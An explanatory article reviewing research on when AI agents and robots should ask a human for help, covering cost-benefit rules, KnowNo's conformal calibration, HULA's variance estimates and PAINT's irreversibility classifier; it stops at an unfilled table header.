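# Training AI agents to know when to ask a human for help

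## When asking for help is worth its cost

AI agents, meaning programs and robots that complete a task through a series of actions, can often ask a person for help. Each request takes some of that person's time, so an agent has to learn which tasks justify the interruption. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. If the robot guesses, it may pick the metal bowl and start a fire, while asking which bowl to use takes the person a few seconds. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a system that aims to ask only as often as it needs to reach a success rate set by the user. KnowNo has a language model propose several next steps, drops the unlikely ones with a statistical method called conformal prediction, and asks the person for help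 if more than one step remains.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Many algorithms keep an estimate, called the Q-value, of the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation. If the Q-values are accurate, the agent can take the action with the highest one, as Torrey and Taylor (2013) explain in *Teaching on a Budget*. The task distribution determines which kinds of task the agent faces and how often. The helper is whoever answers the agent's requests for help. Most intended uses involve a human helper, but most experiments use a program as a stand-in.

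Researchers usually let an agent learn when to ask for help by adding the request to its list of actions. A robot that could move up, down, left or right can then also ask. Vandenhof (2020), in *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this action available in every state at a fixed penalty. The environment may keep changing while the agent asks. In one of the simulated problems in *Learning to Trust* (2025), the agent is chasing a target that keeps moving while the agent stands still to ask.

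An agent that can call a perfect expert without penalty will learn to call it all the time, so the standard method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for each call (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023, *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*). The penalty represents the burden that questions place on people. In *Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003), eight volunteers drove a robot that sent questions to their handheld computers. One volunteer grew tired of answering and ignored the robot until it would not move.

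### The basic rule

Let p be the chance that the agent succeeds alone, h the chance that it succeeds with help, and c the cost of help. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Going ahead alone then earns p on average, and asking earns h − c, so the agent should ask when

h − c > p.

An agent should ask for help only when h − p > c, meaning that help improves its chance of success by more than the cost of asking. A low chance of success is therefore not enough reason to ask. An agent with p = 0.30 should go ahead alone if help would raise its chance only to 0.40 at a cost of 0.15. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) make much the same point in *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* about a chatbot facing a question so hard that clarification would barely improve its answer.

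If a failure does harm, scoring −L instead of 0, acting alone is worth p − (1 − p)L and asking is worth h − (1 − h)L − c, so asking is better when (h − p)(1 + L) > c. Say the kitchen robot is 90% sure that the person means the plastic bowl, a question would settle the matter, and c is 0.15. If the wrong bowl only wastes an attempt (L = 0), asking gains 0.10, which is less than c, so the robot should not ask. If the wrong bowl wrecks the microwave (L = 5), asking gains 0.60, so it should. The robot is equally confident in both cases, which is why a fixed confidence threshold does not transfer well between tasks.

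*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works out the rule for a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must diagnose the cause before choosing a repair. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. A scripted stand-in for the human names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, acting costs 11 − 10p on average and asking costs 6 − 1.5p. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should therefore ask (5.4 against 7.0), and one that is right 80% of the time should act (3.0 against 4.8). If a question costs 1, the threshold rises to 0.82; at 6 it falls to 0.24, and at 10 the robot should never ask. Here h is not constant, because a useless reply leaves the robot with only its own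 diagnosis, so a robot that diagnoses better also does better after asking.

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it decides after hearing the answer to a question than if it decides now. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents built on language models. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want and drafts a few questions, each with a short list of possible answers. For each question, it simulates the answers, revises its probabilities after each one, and works out how good its best action would then be. It asks the question with the largest gain over acting now if that gain outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise it acts. The calculation therefore accounts for ambiguity,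 the risk in the task and the user's effort. In 18 of 20 test conditions, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

This approach depends on the model's own probabilities, which can be poor. Pathak and Krishna tested six open models that take images and text, and found that the models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether their diagnoses were right. The models also didn't ask less often when the penalty for asking quadrupled. Diagnosing a slipped grasp from camera frames is harder than guessing a shopper's preferences, so the two results are compatible. Still, Pathak and Krishna sensibly conclude that robots should decide whether to ask based on measured accuracy.

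A person is also rarely the only source of an answer. In the same simulation, a small classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from the robot's force sensors, compared with at most 55% from its camera, so a robot with force data should check that data before asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that can either keep searching for a missing requirement or ask a human for a fee. In its worked example, the agent asks immediately if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. A higher fee delays the question, but each failed search makes the next one less promising.

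Designers can also directly reward the decision whether to ask, without waiting for the outcome of the task. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that assist a person over many days, gives the agent 1 for rightly going ahead, 1 − c for a needed question, −c for an unneeded one, and −1 for failing to ask when it should have, where c is the penalty for asking. If n is the chance that a question is needed, the expected reward is n − c for asking and 1 − 2n for going ahead. The agent should therefore ask once n exceeds (1 + c)/3, which is 40% when c = 0.2. The scheme only works where someone can label each question as needed or not.

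### Why the mix of tasks matters

So far the agent has known its chances on the task in front of it. Often it does not, and then the task distribution decides what it learns. Take h = 0.95 and c = 0.15, so that asking always earns 0.80, and let there be easy tasks with p = 0.97 and hard ones with p = 0.30. The average reward per task is then:

| Share of hard tasks | Never ask | Always ask | Ask only on hard tasks |
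|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.903 | 0.80 | 0.953 |
| 25% | 0.803 | 0.80 | 0.928 |
| 50% | 0.635 | 0.80 | 0.885 |

An agent that can tell hard tasks from easy ones should ask only on the hard ones, whatever share of tasks is hard. If it can't tell them apart, it has to treat every task alike, and reinforcement learning will push it toward never asking or always asking, whichever has the higher average reward (the first two columns). Never asking earns 0.97 − 0.67f, where f is the share of hard tasks, and this drops below the 0.80 from always asking when f is above about 25%. The agent therefore learns to always ask above that share and never to ask below it, even though asking would raise its reward on each hard task from 0.30 to 0.80. If an agent trained on 10% hard tasks is then used where half the tasks are hard, it will earn 0.635, while always asking would earn 0.80.

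The switching point rises with c. An agent that cannot tell the tasks apart should start asking when about 10% of them are hard if c = 0.05, but only when about 63% are hard if c = 0.40. Once c reaches 0.65, asking is not worthwhile even on the hard tasks. Asking on easy tasks is not worthwhile even at c = 0, because the agent does slightly better there alone. In the table, the ability to recognize a hard task is worth 0.05 per task when 10% are hard, about 0.125 when 25% are, and 0.085 when half are. It is worth most near the switching point, where never asking and always asking are about equally bad.

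Li and colleagues ran an experiment along these lines with a bot that answers questions about films. The bot could ask its teacher one question before answering. It earned 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for asking. The researchers varied this penalty from 0 to 2, where 2 is the gain from turning a wrong answer into a right one. In one task, a "good student" never saw misspelled words, a "poor student" saw them in every question, and a "medium student" got an even mix. The good student had no need to ask. The poor student always asked when the penalty was low, but as the penalty rose, it asked less and its accuracy fell. Across the tasks shown, good students stopped asking at a lower penalty than medium and poor ones, as the rule predicts. However, Li and colleagues used simulated teachers for this part of the work and allowed only one form of question per task.

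### Why agents need help, and what they can get

The microwave case is one of missing information. The robot can lift either bowl, but even a smarter robot would still not know for certain which one the person meant. Dong and colleagues give the example of a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the budget and preferred departure time. However, the agent does not need a person to fill every gap. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) separates information already in the conversation, information the agent can look up with its tools, and information only the user has. A blocker is a gap, ambiguity or contradiction that the agent can resolve only by asking. Researchers can deliberately plant blockers in training tasks.

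An agent may also need help because it lacks a skill rather than information. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes CoBot, a wheeled robot that accompanies visitors to their meetings in a university building. CoBot has no arms, so its chance p of opening a door without help is 0, and it always asks. It also sometimes loses track of where it is, which is a lack of information. In both cases, the same rule applies, which is to ask if p is below a threshold. More training can supply some missing skills, but it can't make up for CoBot's lack of arms.

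Even when an agent has the skill and most of the information it needs, it may do well to ask if a mistake would cause irreversible harm. L is large in such cases, and trial and error is a bad way to learn about them, since the agent may not get another try after its first error. In one of the simulated mazes that Singi and colleagues used, stepping into a trap ends the attempt, and the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty was highest next to the traps. They also describe an earlier method, PAINT, which trains a classifier to recognize irreversible states and queries an expert when the agent cannot avoid entering one.

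The form of help also varies. A helper can give an answer, such as "the plastic one" or "you are outside room 7412", but the agent must still finish the job, so an answer is of little use to an agent that lacks the skill. A helper can instead tell the agent which action to take next. Torrey and Taylor favor this form because teacher and student need to share only a set of actions. The helper can also take control. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), an agent called the novice decides at every time step whether it or an expert will act, and it can take control back. Each step the expert takes incurs a penalty, set as a fraction of the average reward an expert earns per step. If that fraction is 1, a novice that hands over the whole task ends up with roughly zero reward. CoBot received more than one kind of help, since a visitor could tell it where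 it was or open the door.

### From apprentice learners to language-model agents

Amir, Kamar and colleagues, in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, trace the student-teacher form of reinforcement learning to Clouse's *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). Clouse's student program asked for advice when the estimated values of its actions were close together, a sign that it did not know which to take. Robots that asked people questions followed, including one built by Fong and colleagues and, by 2010, CoBot. In 2013 Torrey and Taylor limited how often the teacher could give advice and let it choose when to do so. Amir and colleagues later found that the best strategy of this kind brought a Pac-Man player to about 3,056 points after 200 training games, against 2,688 for the next best method. But the teacher had to watch the whole time, so they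 had the student call for attention first. Li and colleagues applied a penalty for asking questions to dialogue in 2016, and Ren and colleagues had robots that plan with language models ask for help in 2023. By 2026 much of the work concerned language-model agents that use software tools on a user's behalf. *Ask Less, Ask Better*, from October of that year, gives such agents a budget of interruptions and uses a second language model to score how demanding each question is and whether it was justified.

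## Setting the asking threshold from sample tasks

A language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its chance of success, so KnowNo, the planner from the microwave example, first tests the model on sample tasks for which a person has already marked the right answer. If the model often gives the right answer a probability of only 0.3, the robot cannot safely rule out an option at 0.3. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and KnowNo uses the results from the sample tasks to set the probability below which the robot drops an option.

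### From an instruction to a question

Suppose a Coke, a bottle of tea and a Pepsi are on a kitchen counter, and someone says "Put the Coke in the drawer please" to a robot that can see two drawers. A language model writes four plausible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then asks the model for the letter of the correct option and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter.

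Ren and colleagues use letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. In the least ambiguous setting, a simulated robot asked for help on 32% of tasks when they scored sentences, compared with 18% when they scored letters. In the setting where the options varied most in length, it asked on every task with sentences and on 79% with letters.

The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. If several remain, it shows them to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if the right one is missing. If the right choice is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the action.

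The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's probabilities into sets of answers with a known chance of containing the true one. Each of the N sample tasks gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true option, so a high score means that the model thought the true option unlikely. If ε is the permitted error rate, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

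⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call that score q. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, and on a new task

P(the true option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains the reason. If the new task comes from the same source as the samples, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. So, barring ties, the score has a k/(N + 1) chance of being no higher than the k-th smallest sample score. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. A poor model leads to a low cut-off and many questions, but the true option still makes the list often enough.

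### A worked example

With 19 sample tasks and a permitted error rate of 20%, the position is (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 16. If the 16th smallest score is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3.

If someone asks for "the plastic bowl" and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.85 and the metal one 0.08, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts. If the instruction is just "the bowl" and the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.38, both remain and the robot asks. The robot can still choose wrongly without asking, and the 20% allowance covers such mistakes. For example, if the model gives the metal bowl 0.75 and the plastic one 0.20, the robot will put the metal bowl in the microwave even if the person meant the plastic one.

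The 80% figure is an average over possible batches of sample tasks as well as over new tasks. The real rate for a particular batch of 19 typically falls between about 71% and 89%. With 400 samples, the typical range is about 78% to 82%. Ren and colleagues use 400 samples and also calibrate to a slightly stricter error rate, so that 99% of possible batches would meet the target. For a 15% target error rate, this means calibrating at roughly 11%, which lowers the cut-off and makes the agent ask for help somewhat more often.

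### How the sample tasks set the request rate

Suppose a robot faces two kinds of task. On clear tasks, the model gives the true option a probability of at least 0.70. On ambiguous tasks, the person does not say which drawer they want. People mean the top and middle drawers equally often, but the model always gives the top drawer a probability of 0.70 and the middle drawer 0.25. An ambiguous sample scores 0.30 if the person meant the top drawer and 0.75 if they meant the middle one.

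If 6 of the 19 samples are ambiguous and the person meant the middle drawer in 3 of them, 16 scores are 0.30 or less, so q is 0.30 and the cut-off is 0.70. The robot keeps only the top drawer, never asks, and gets half of the ambiguous tasks wrong. If 8 samples are ambiguous and the person meant the middle drawer in 4, only 15 scores are 0.30 or less, so q rises to 0.75 and the cut-off falls to 0.25. The robot then asks about every ambiguous task, as well as any clear task on which a wrong option reaches 0.25.

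So with two more ambiguous samples, the same robot goes from never asking to asking on at least 42% of tasks, if its tasks have the same mix as the samples. With many samples, the robot starts asking when the share of ambiguous tasks exceeds twice the permitted error rate, which is 40% for an error rate of 20% and 10% for an error rate of 5%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning that cannot tell hard tasks from easy ones switches just as abruptly, but its switching point depends on the penalty for asking, which KnowNo replaces with the permitted error rate.

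In simulation, Ren and colleagues set a separate asking threshold for each of three kinds of vague instruction, allowing a 15% error rate each time. The robot asked on 18% of tasks with odd names for objects or colors, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, 69% of those with vague positions ("next to the green bowl"), and 79% of those with vague numbers ("a few blocks"). A two-armed robot that received only ambiguous instructions asked on 92% of tasks. But each robot's test tasks were as ambiguous as the sample tasks used to set its threshold, so these rates also reflect how ambiguous the test tasks were.

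### Tasks with several steps

A robot that sorts three items makes several choices, and each choice affects what it sees next. The steps of one task are therefore not independent samples, and the ranking argument does not apply to each step separately. Ren and colleagues apply it to whole tasks instead, and score each task by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step. If the model's confidence in the correct step is 0.9, then 0.8, then 0.35, the task's score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

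The robot then uses the same cut-off at every step. If the right option reaches the cut-off at the step where the model gives it the lowest probability, it reaches the cut-off at every other step too, so the right option is available throughout the task with probability at least 1 − ε. Longer tasks tend to lower the cut-off, because each extra step is another chance for the model to give the right option a low probability.

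Sometimes more than one option is acceptable, as when a person asks for a soda and there is both a Coke and a Sprite. In that case the method uses the acceptable option with the highest probability, and guarantees only that at least one acceptable option stays in the set. In tasks with several steps, the proof also assumes that the person picks the acceptable option the model ranks highest, so the robot lists the options in ranked order.

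### How much help KnowNo saved

The main comparison is with Simple Set, which adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the target success rate. It uses the same probabilities as KnowNo but does not calibrate them. In another baseline, Ensemble Set, the model answers 20 times with different examples in its prompt, and the frequency of each answer serves as its probability. Two other baselines rely on prompts alone. In Prompt Set, the model lists the options that might be right, and in Binary, it labels itself certain or uncertain.

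In 200 simulated trials per method and setting, KnowNo stayed closest overall to its 85% target. Ensemble Set did well at lower success levels but needed 20 times the computation, and the prompt-only methods gave the user no way to choose a success rate. Two experiments on real robots followed. One robot sorted toy food by a person's partly hidden preferences, and the other fetched and put away objects in an office kitchen. Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set so that both methods would choose correct plans equally often:

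| Experiment and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Request rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | 0 |

The paper's main result is a 10–24% reduction in help compared with the baselines, with the largest reduction in the more ambiguous simulated tasks. On the real robots, help fell by 14 percentage points, or a little under a fifth of Simple Set's requests. This is useful, but the sorting robot still asked at least once in 92% of its trials.

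Replacing the language model, Google's PaLM 2, with the weaker GPT-3.5 raised the rate of help requests in the kitchen tasks from 67% to 86%, while the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%. GPT-3.5 was biased toward the answer letters D and E, and the lower cut-off compensated by making the agent ask more questions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the samples. The experiments met this condition because Ren and colleagues wrote the possible scenes, goals and instructions themselves, then drew both the samples and the new tasks from them at random. For a robot in a home, they imagine collecting samples from the owner, who would say what each instruction meant. If the owner's habits later change, the old cut-off may be wrong. If every new task were ambiguous, the drawer robot with 6 ambiguous samples out of 19 would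 still never ask, and it would succeed only half the time.

Robots often break this condition. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) points out that a robot's decisions depend on one another, its surroundings change, and an expert labels its actions only occasionally. The paper extends online conformal prediction, which updates the threshold during use, to work with these occasional labels.

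The method also assumes that the person always answers correctly. The kitchen robot asked on 67% of its tasks, so if 5% of the answers were wrong, its rate of correct plans could fall by about 3 points. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers do not yet understand well how people use these sets of options. A person may care more about how many options the set has, or how much harm a bad decision would do, than about whether the set contains the right answer.

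A more serious problem, even with a perfect helper, is that the success rate is an average. The drawer robot that never asks succeeds on about 84% of its tasks, above its 80% target, but fails on half of the ambiguous ones. Similarly, in the kitchen tasks, when the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", KnowNo kept only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer. This counted as a success because the person happened to mean the top drawer. Calibrating separately for each kind of task would help, but the robot would have to recognize which kind it was facing, and each kind would need enough samples.

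An average success rate can hide that a robot asks for help too often on some tasks and too rarely on others. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on kitchen tasks that included safety hazards, with a target success rate of 85%. The robot reached 84.5%, but it asked for help on 51.3% of the clear tasks, and when it was confident enough to act alone, it was wrong 35.3% of the time.

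### Better probabilities, fewer questions

Conformal prediction can correct a model's overconfidence on average, but a single cut-off can't separate clear tasks from ambiguous ones if the model's probabilities don't. Several successors to KnowNo are therefore designed to improve the probabilities before calibration. *LBAP* (2024), for example, adds a check on whether each option is feasible.

Liang and colleagues have the model reason about the ambiguity before it assigns probabilities to the options. They build a library of 400 solved tasks by showing the model the correct options for each task and having it explain why they are correct. On a new task, the model reads the three most similar examples and explains which options fit the instruction. The true option then tends to get a higher probability, so q falls, the cut-off rises, and fewer wrong options stay in the set.

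| Method | Calibrated | Success | Request rate | Clear tasks it asked about | Wrong when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | Yes | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Prompt Set | No | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Introspective planning | Yes | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning | No | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The version without calibration, in which the model simply names the options it considers valid, got the best results. Even Prompt Set, which did worst in KnowNo's own tests with an older model, nearly matched KnowNo's success here and rarely asked about clear tasks. Liang and colleagues see a trade-off, because the uncalibrated version does not guarantee a success rate. They also note that their calibration treats the options as mutually exclusive, which does not suit tasks with several valid answers. A designer with a good model could reasonably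 skip the cut-off and use the labeled samples only to measure how often the robot succeeds, but could not then set the success rate in advance.

Another approach is to include the cut-off in the planner's training. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes a small language model, Gemma3-1B, to carry out written instructions in a grid world with six possible actions. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct action. *CoFineLLM* adds a penalty that applies only when the correct action's probability reaches the cut-off and that of the most probable wrong action exceeds it. The further the wrong action's probability is above the cut-off, the larger the penalty. Because training changes the model's probabilities, the program regularly recomputes the cut-off from 400 sample tasks.

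Before training, the model kept all six actions at every step and so asked at every step. After training, the share of steps on which it asked depended on the target:

| Target success rate | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which made the model better at the tasks. The penalty helped further, though it made little difference at the strictest target. At the 95% target, it raised the share of missions the agent completed without help from 41.2% to 49.8%. Both models succeeded more often than their targets required, reaching 96–97% at the 85% setting, so some of the remaining requests were probably unnecessary. Wang and colleagues report a similar benefit in a changed environment, though the guarantee does not cover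 such changes.

### From correct choices to completed tasks

KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. The kitchen robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but finished the task only 76% of the time, because its arm completed only about 86% of its actions.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the robot chooses among movements it can produce. Its policy proposes ten sequences of movements, a learned simulator predicts the result of each, and a model that handles images and text describes the results in words. These descriptions are the robot's options, along with "none of the above". If one description remains after the cut-off, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and correct its movements, and later learns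 from the correction.

The model also lists what the person might have meant before it scores the options. For example, the instruction might be to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". If all ten proposals use the right-hand hole, a model that scores them directly will give that hole a very high probability. If it first lists the possibility that the person is left-handed, some of that probability moves to "none of the above".

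Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 samples, half ambiguous and half clear. They score each sample by its least probable acceptable option, whereas KnowNo uses the most probable one. The prediction set should therefore contain every acceptable option, so that the robot asks which bin the person wants instead of picking one. Asking is sensible if people usually have an unstated preference, but it wastes their time if any bin will do.

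An earlier version without calibration succeeded in 50% of 20 trials with ambiguous instructions to put a cup in a bin. Asking questions raised this to 65%, and learning from corrections raised it to 80%. Human intervention took up 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the policy triggered the request. These figures count each question as a single step, so they are a poor measure of the work of answering questions. The guarantee also assumes that the simulator's predictions and the descriptions of them are accurate.

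*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the asking threshold on complete attempts at a task, so that its guarantee covers failures of any kind. Before each movement, a simulated robot arm looks up recorded demonstrations of similar situations. A small added network estimates how far the proposed movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds the threshold. The help comes from a separately trained policy, which supplies the next movement. Other signals can replace the distance estimate, such as the variance in future reward that Singi and colleagues use.

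The method tests ten thresholds. For each one, the robot attempts 200 sample tasks with help available, and its failures are counted. A threshold passes only if a robot whose true failure rate was at the permitted limit would have at most a 0.5% chance of failing that few times. Of the thresholds that pass, the method uses the one with the fewest requests for help. If the limit is 10%, even 50 attempts without a failure would not be enough to pass, because the probability of that result is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.52%, slightly above the cutoff.

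Small samples make the robot ask for help more often because they provide too little evidence that a less cautious threshold is safe. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of sample attempts from 50 to 400, the share of decision points at which the robot asked for help fell from 55.1% to 45.9%, while the success rate stayed at about 72%. These figures all come from the same test tasks, unlike those for KnowNo's three kinds of vague instruction, so the difference is due to calibration alone.

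The examples used to train the uncertainty estimate also mattered. With the same robot model, adding misleading demonstrations, such as ones from the wrong task or the wrong stage of the right task, cut requests for help from 61.7% to 49.0% of decision points and slightly raised the success rate. This robot succeeded on 62.8% of tasks without help, 72.0% when it used the estimate to decide when to ask, and 65.5% when it asked equally often at random moments.

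Across three robot models and four groups of tasks, the method met its target in 11 of 12 cases. In the twelfth, the success rate was 78.9%, against a target of 80%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the limited number of test runs may explain the gap. But with 200 sample attempts, a threshold should pass only if about 25 or fewer of them fail, so one would expect a success rate nearer 87%, about 8 points above the actual result.

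This kind of calibration also takes a lot of work. Trying ten thresholds on each of 200 tasks takes 2,000 attempts, with the helper on call throughout, whereas labeling 400 single-step samples for KnowNo took about an hour and a half. Each time the robot adds the helper's corrections to its stored demonstrations, its behavior changes, and it must be recalibrated on new tasks.

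## Learning to ask with and without a helper during training

Calibration adjusts when an already trained agent asks for help. An agent can also learn when to ask while it learns the task, either with a helper available or without one. Singi and colleagues compared these two kinds of training in simulated mazes. The "penalty-based agent" can call a helper during training and loses some reward each time it does. Their own design, HULA (Human-in-the-loop Uncertainty-aware Learning Agent), trains alone and learns to estimate the variance of its future reward from each position. After training, it calls the helper whenever this variance reaches a threshold.

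The helper in these mazes always gives the best move, so the first agent needs a penalty for asking. Changing that penalty requires training another agent. HULA is trained only once, because changing its threshold afterward changes how often it asks.

### Estimating the variance of future reward

The total reward an agent collects from some point onward is its return, R. The Q-value, Q, is the average return. HULA also estimates the average of the squared return, called the second moment and written M. The variance is then

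variance = M − Q².

Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for falling into a trap. From a square next to the trap, it reaches the goal 80% of the time. Q is 0.8, and M is also 0.8 because squaring 1 or 0 doesn't change it. The variance, M − Q², is therefore 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. From a square where the agent always reaches the goal, Q and M are both 1 and the variance is 0.

The agent can learn M one step at a time, just as it learns Q. If an action earns r now and the return from the next step onward is R′, the whole return is r + γR′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Squaring this gives r² + 2γrR′ + γ²R′². The agent has estimates of the averages of R′ and R′² at the next step, so it can put those in:

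M(s, a) ← r² + 2γ r Q(s′, a′) + γ² M(s′, a′),

where s and a are the current state and action, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there. In words, the new estimate combines the squared reward for this step, the squared return expected afterward, and a term for how the two interact. The agent moves its old estimate only part of the way toward the new one each time, so after many visits the estimate averages over everything that can happen next. Singi and colleagues print the middle term without the r, but squaring the return gives the version above.

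In the square one step before the risky one, with a step penalty of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, Q is −0.1 + 0.72 = 0.62, M is 0.01 − 0.144 + 0.648 = 0.514, and the variance is about 0.13. The uncertainty next to the trap therefore spreads back to the squares that lead there and shrinks with distance.

To check the estimates, Singi and colleagues ran the trained agent many times from each state and measured how much its return varied. Of the ten states with the highest estimated variance, between six and eight were among the true top ten, depending on the maze. In the maze with the worst estimates, only one of the estimated top five was among the true top five.

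### Where variance misleads

Variance does not measure how much a helper would add. If an agent succeeds with probability p and scores 1 or 0, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Agents with success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 both have a variance of 0.16, although a perfect helper would raise the first agent's probability by 0.8 and the second's by only 0.2. CoBot, the armless robot that always asks people to open doors, would never ask under HULA's rule, because it is certain to fail without help and its variance is therefore zero.

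Singi and colleagues reason that when an agent is certain of the outcome, help has fewer ways to improve it. This is true when the agent is certain it will succeed, but not when it is certain it will fail. An agent could avoid treating these cases alike by comparing the return it expects on its own with the return it would earn with help, but an agent that trains alone has never seen what help does.

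### The three mazes

In two of the mazes, the trap world and the shortcut world, the agent knows where it is but moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.45 and otherwise in a random one. The helper always moves in the direction it chooses. In the third maze, the agent sees only the five-by-five patch of squares around it, so some places look identical, while the helper sees the whole map. Singi and colleagues varied the penalty and the threshold, then compared the agents' returns at the same number of calls. They subtracted nothing for calls in the final test.

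In the trap world, the two agents did about equally well. HULA called the helper in sensible places even though it had never trained with the helper.

In the shortcut world, the penalty-based agent earned more. It took the dangerous shortcut because it had learned that it could call the helper there, while HULA went around. An agent that trains alone, as HULA does, can learn where it is at risk but can't plan around help. For example, suppose the long route earns 0.60 on average, and the shortcut earns 0.40 alone but 0.90 with two calls. At a penalty of 0.10 per call, the penalty-based agent values the shortcut at 0.70 and takes it. HULA values the shortcut at 0.40, so it takes the long route, where it has little reason to call the helper.

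In the same maze, the penalty-based agent never learned to finish the task with exactly two calls, whatever penalty Singi and colleagues tried, while HULA could work with a range of call budgets. They suggest that a high penalty distorts the reward and interferes with learning the task. But even for an agent that learns perfectly, there can be numbers of calls that no penalty makes the best choice. Suppose an agent can earn 0.60 with no calls, 0.65 with two and 0.90 with four, before penalties. Two calls beat none only if the penalty per call is below 0.025, and beat four only if it is above 0.125, so no penalty makes two calls the best choice.

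In the maze with the limited view, HULA got more reward than the other agent when each could make three to eight calls, and the two did equally well with more calls. The agent doesn't know its position in this maze, and variance is high in the places it can't tell apart, so HULA used its few calls where they mattered.

Each penalty-based agent called the helper about 70,000 times while training in the slippery mazes. If a person took five seconds to answer each call, training one agent at one penalty would take about 97 hours of that person's time. The problems are also very small, and in the slippery mazes each agent was tested on the map it trained on, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

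### Recognizing when the agent is stuck

An agent that has already fallen into a pit is certain to earn nothing more, so its variance is low and HULA's rule would not make it ask for help. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, designed PAINT to handle this situation during training, when someone usually has to watch a robot and put back any object it knocks off the table. They call a state irreversible if the agent cannot get from it back to where it started. In PAINT, the agent asks for a reset, in which a person restores the starting position.

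PAINT trains a classifier to estimate whether the current state is reversible, and the agent asks for a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. A person provides the training labels at each reset. They don't have to label every state, which would take far too long, because every state before a reversible one is also reversible and every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. The program can therefore use binary search to find the first irreversible state.

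Suppose a mug rolls out of reach at step 700 of 1,000. The program asks about step 500, and the person answers that the mug was still within reach, so the program labels the first 500 steps as within reach. It then asks about step 750, where the mug was already lost, and labels every later step as out of reach. About ten answers are enough to label all 1,000 steps.

The labels also teach the agent to avoid getting stuck. PAINT values any action that leads to an irreversible state below the worst possible result of staying in reversible states. In some tasks, the agent also moves at random for a while after it judges itself stuck, which gives the classifier more examples of irreversible states. In the maze task, the agent learned more slowly without this step.

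Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks:

| Task | What the agent cannot undo | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
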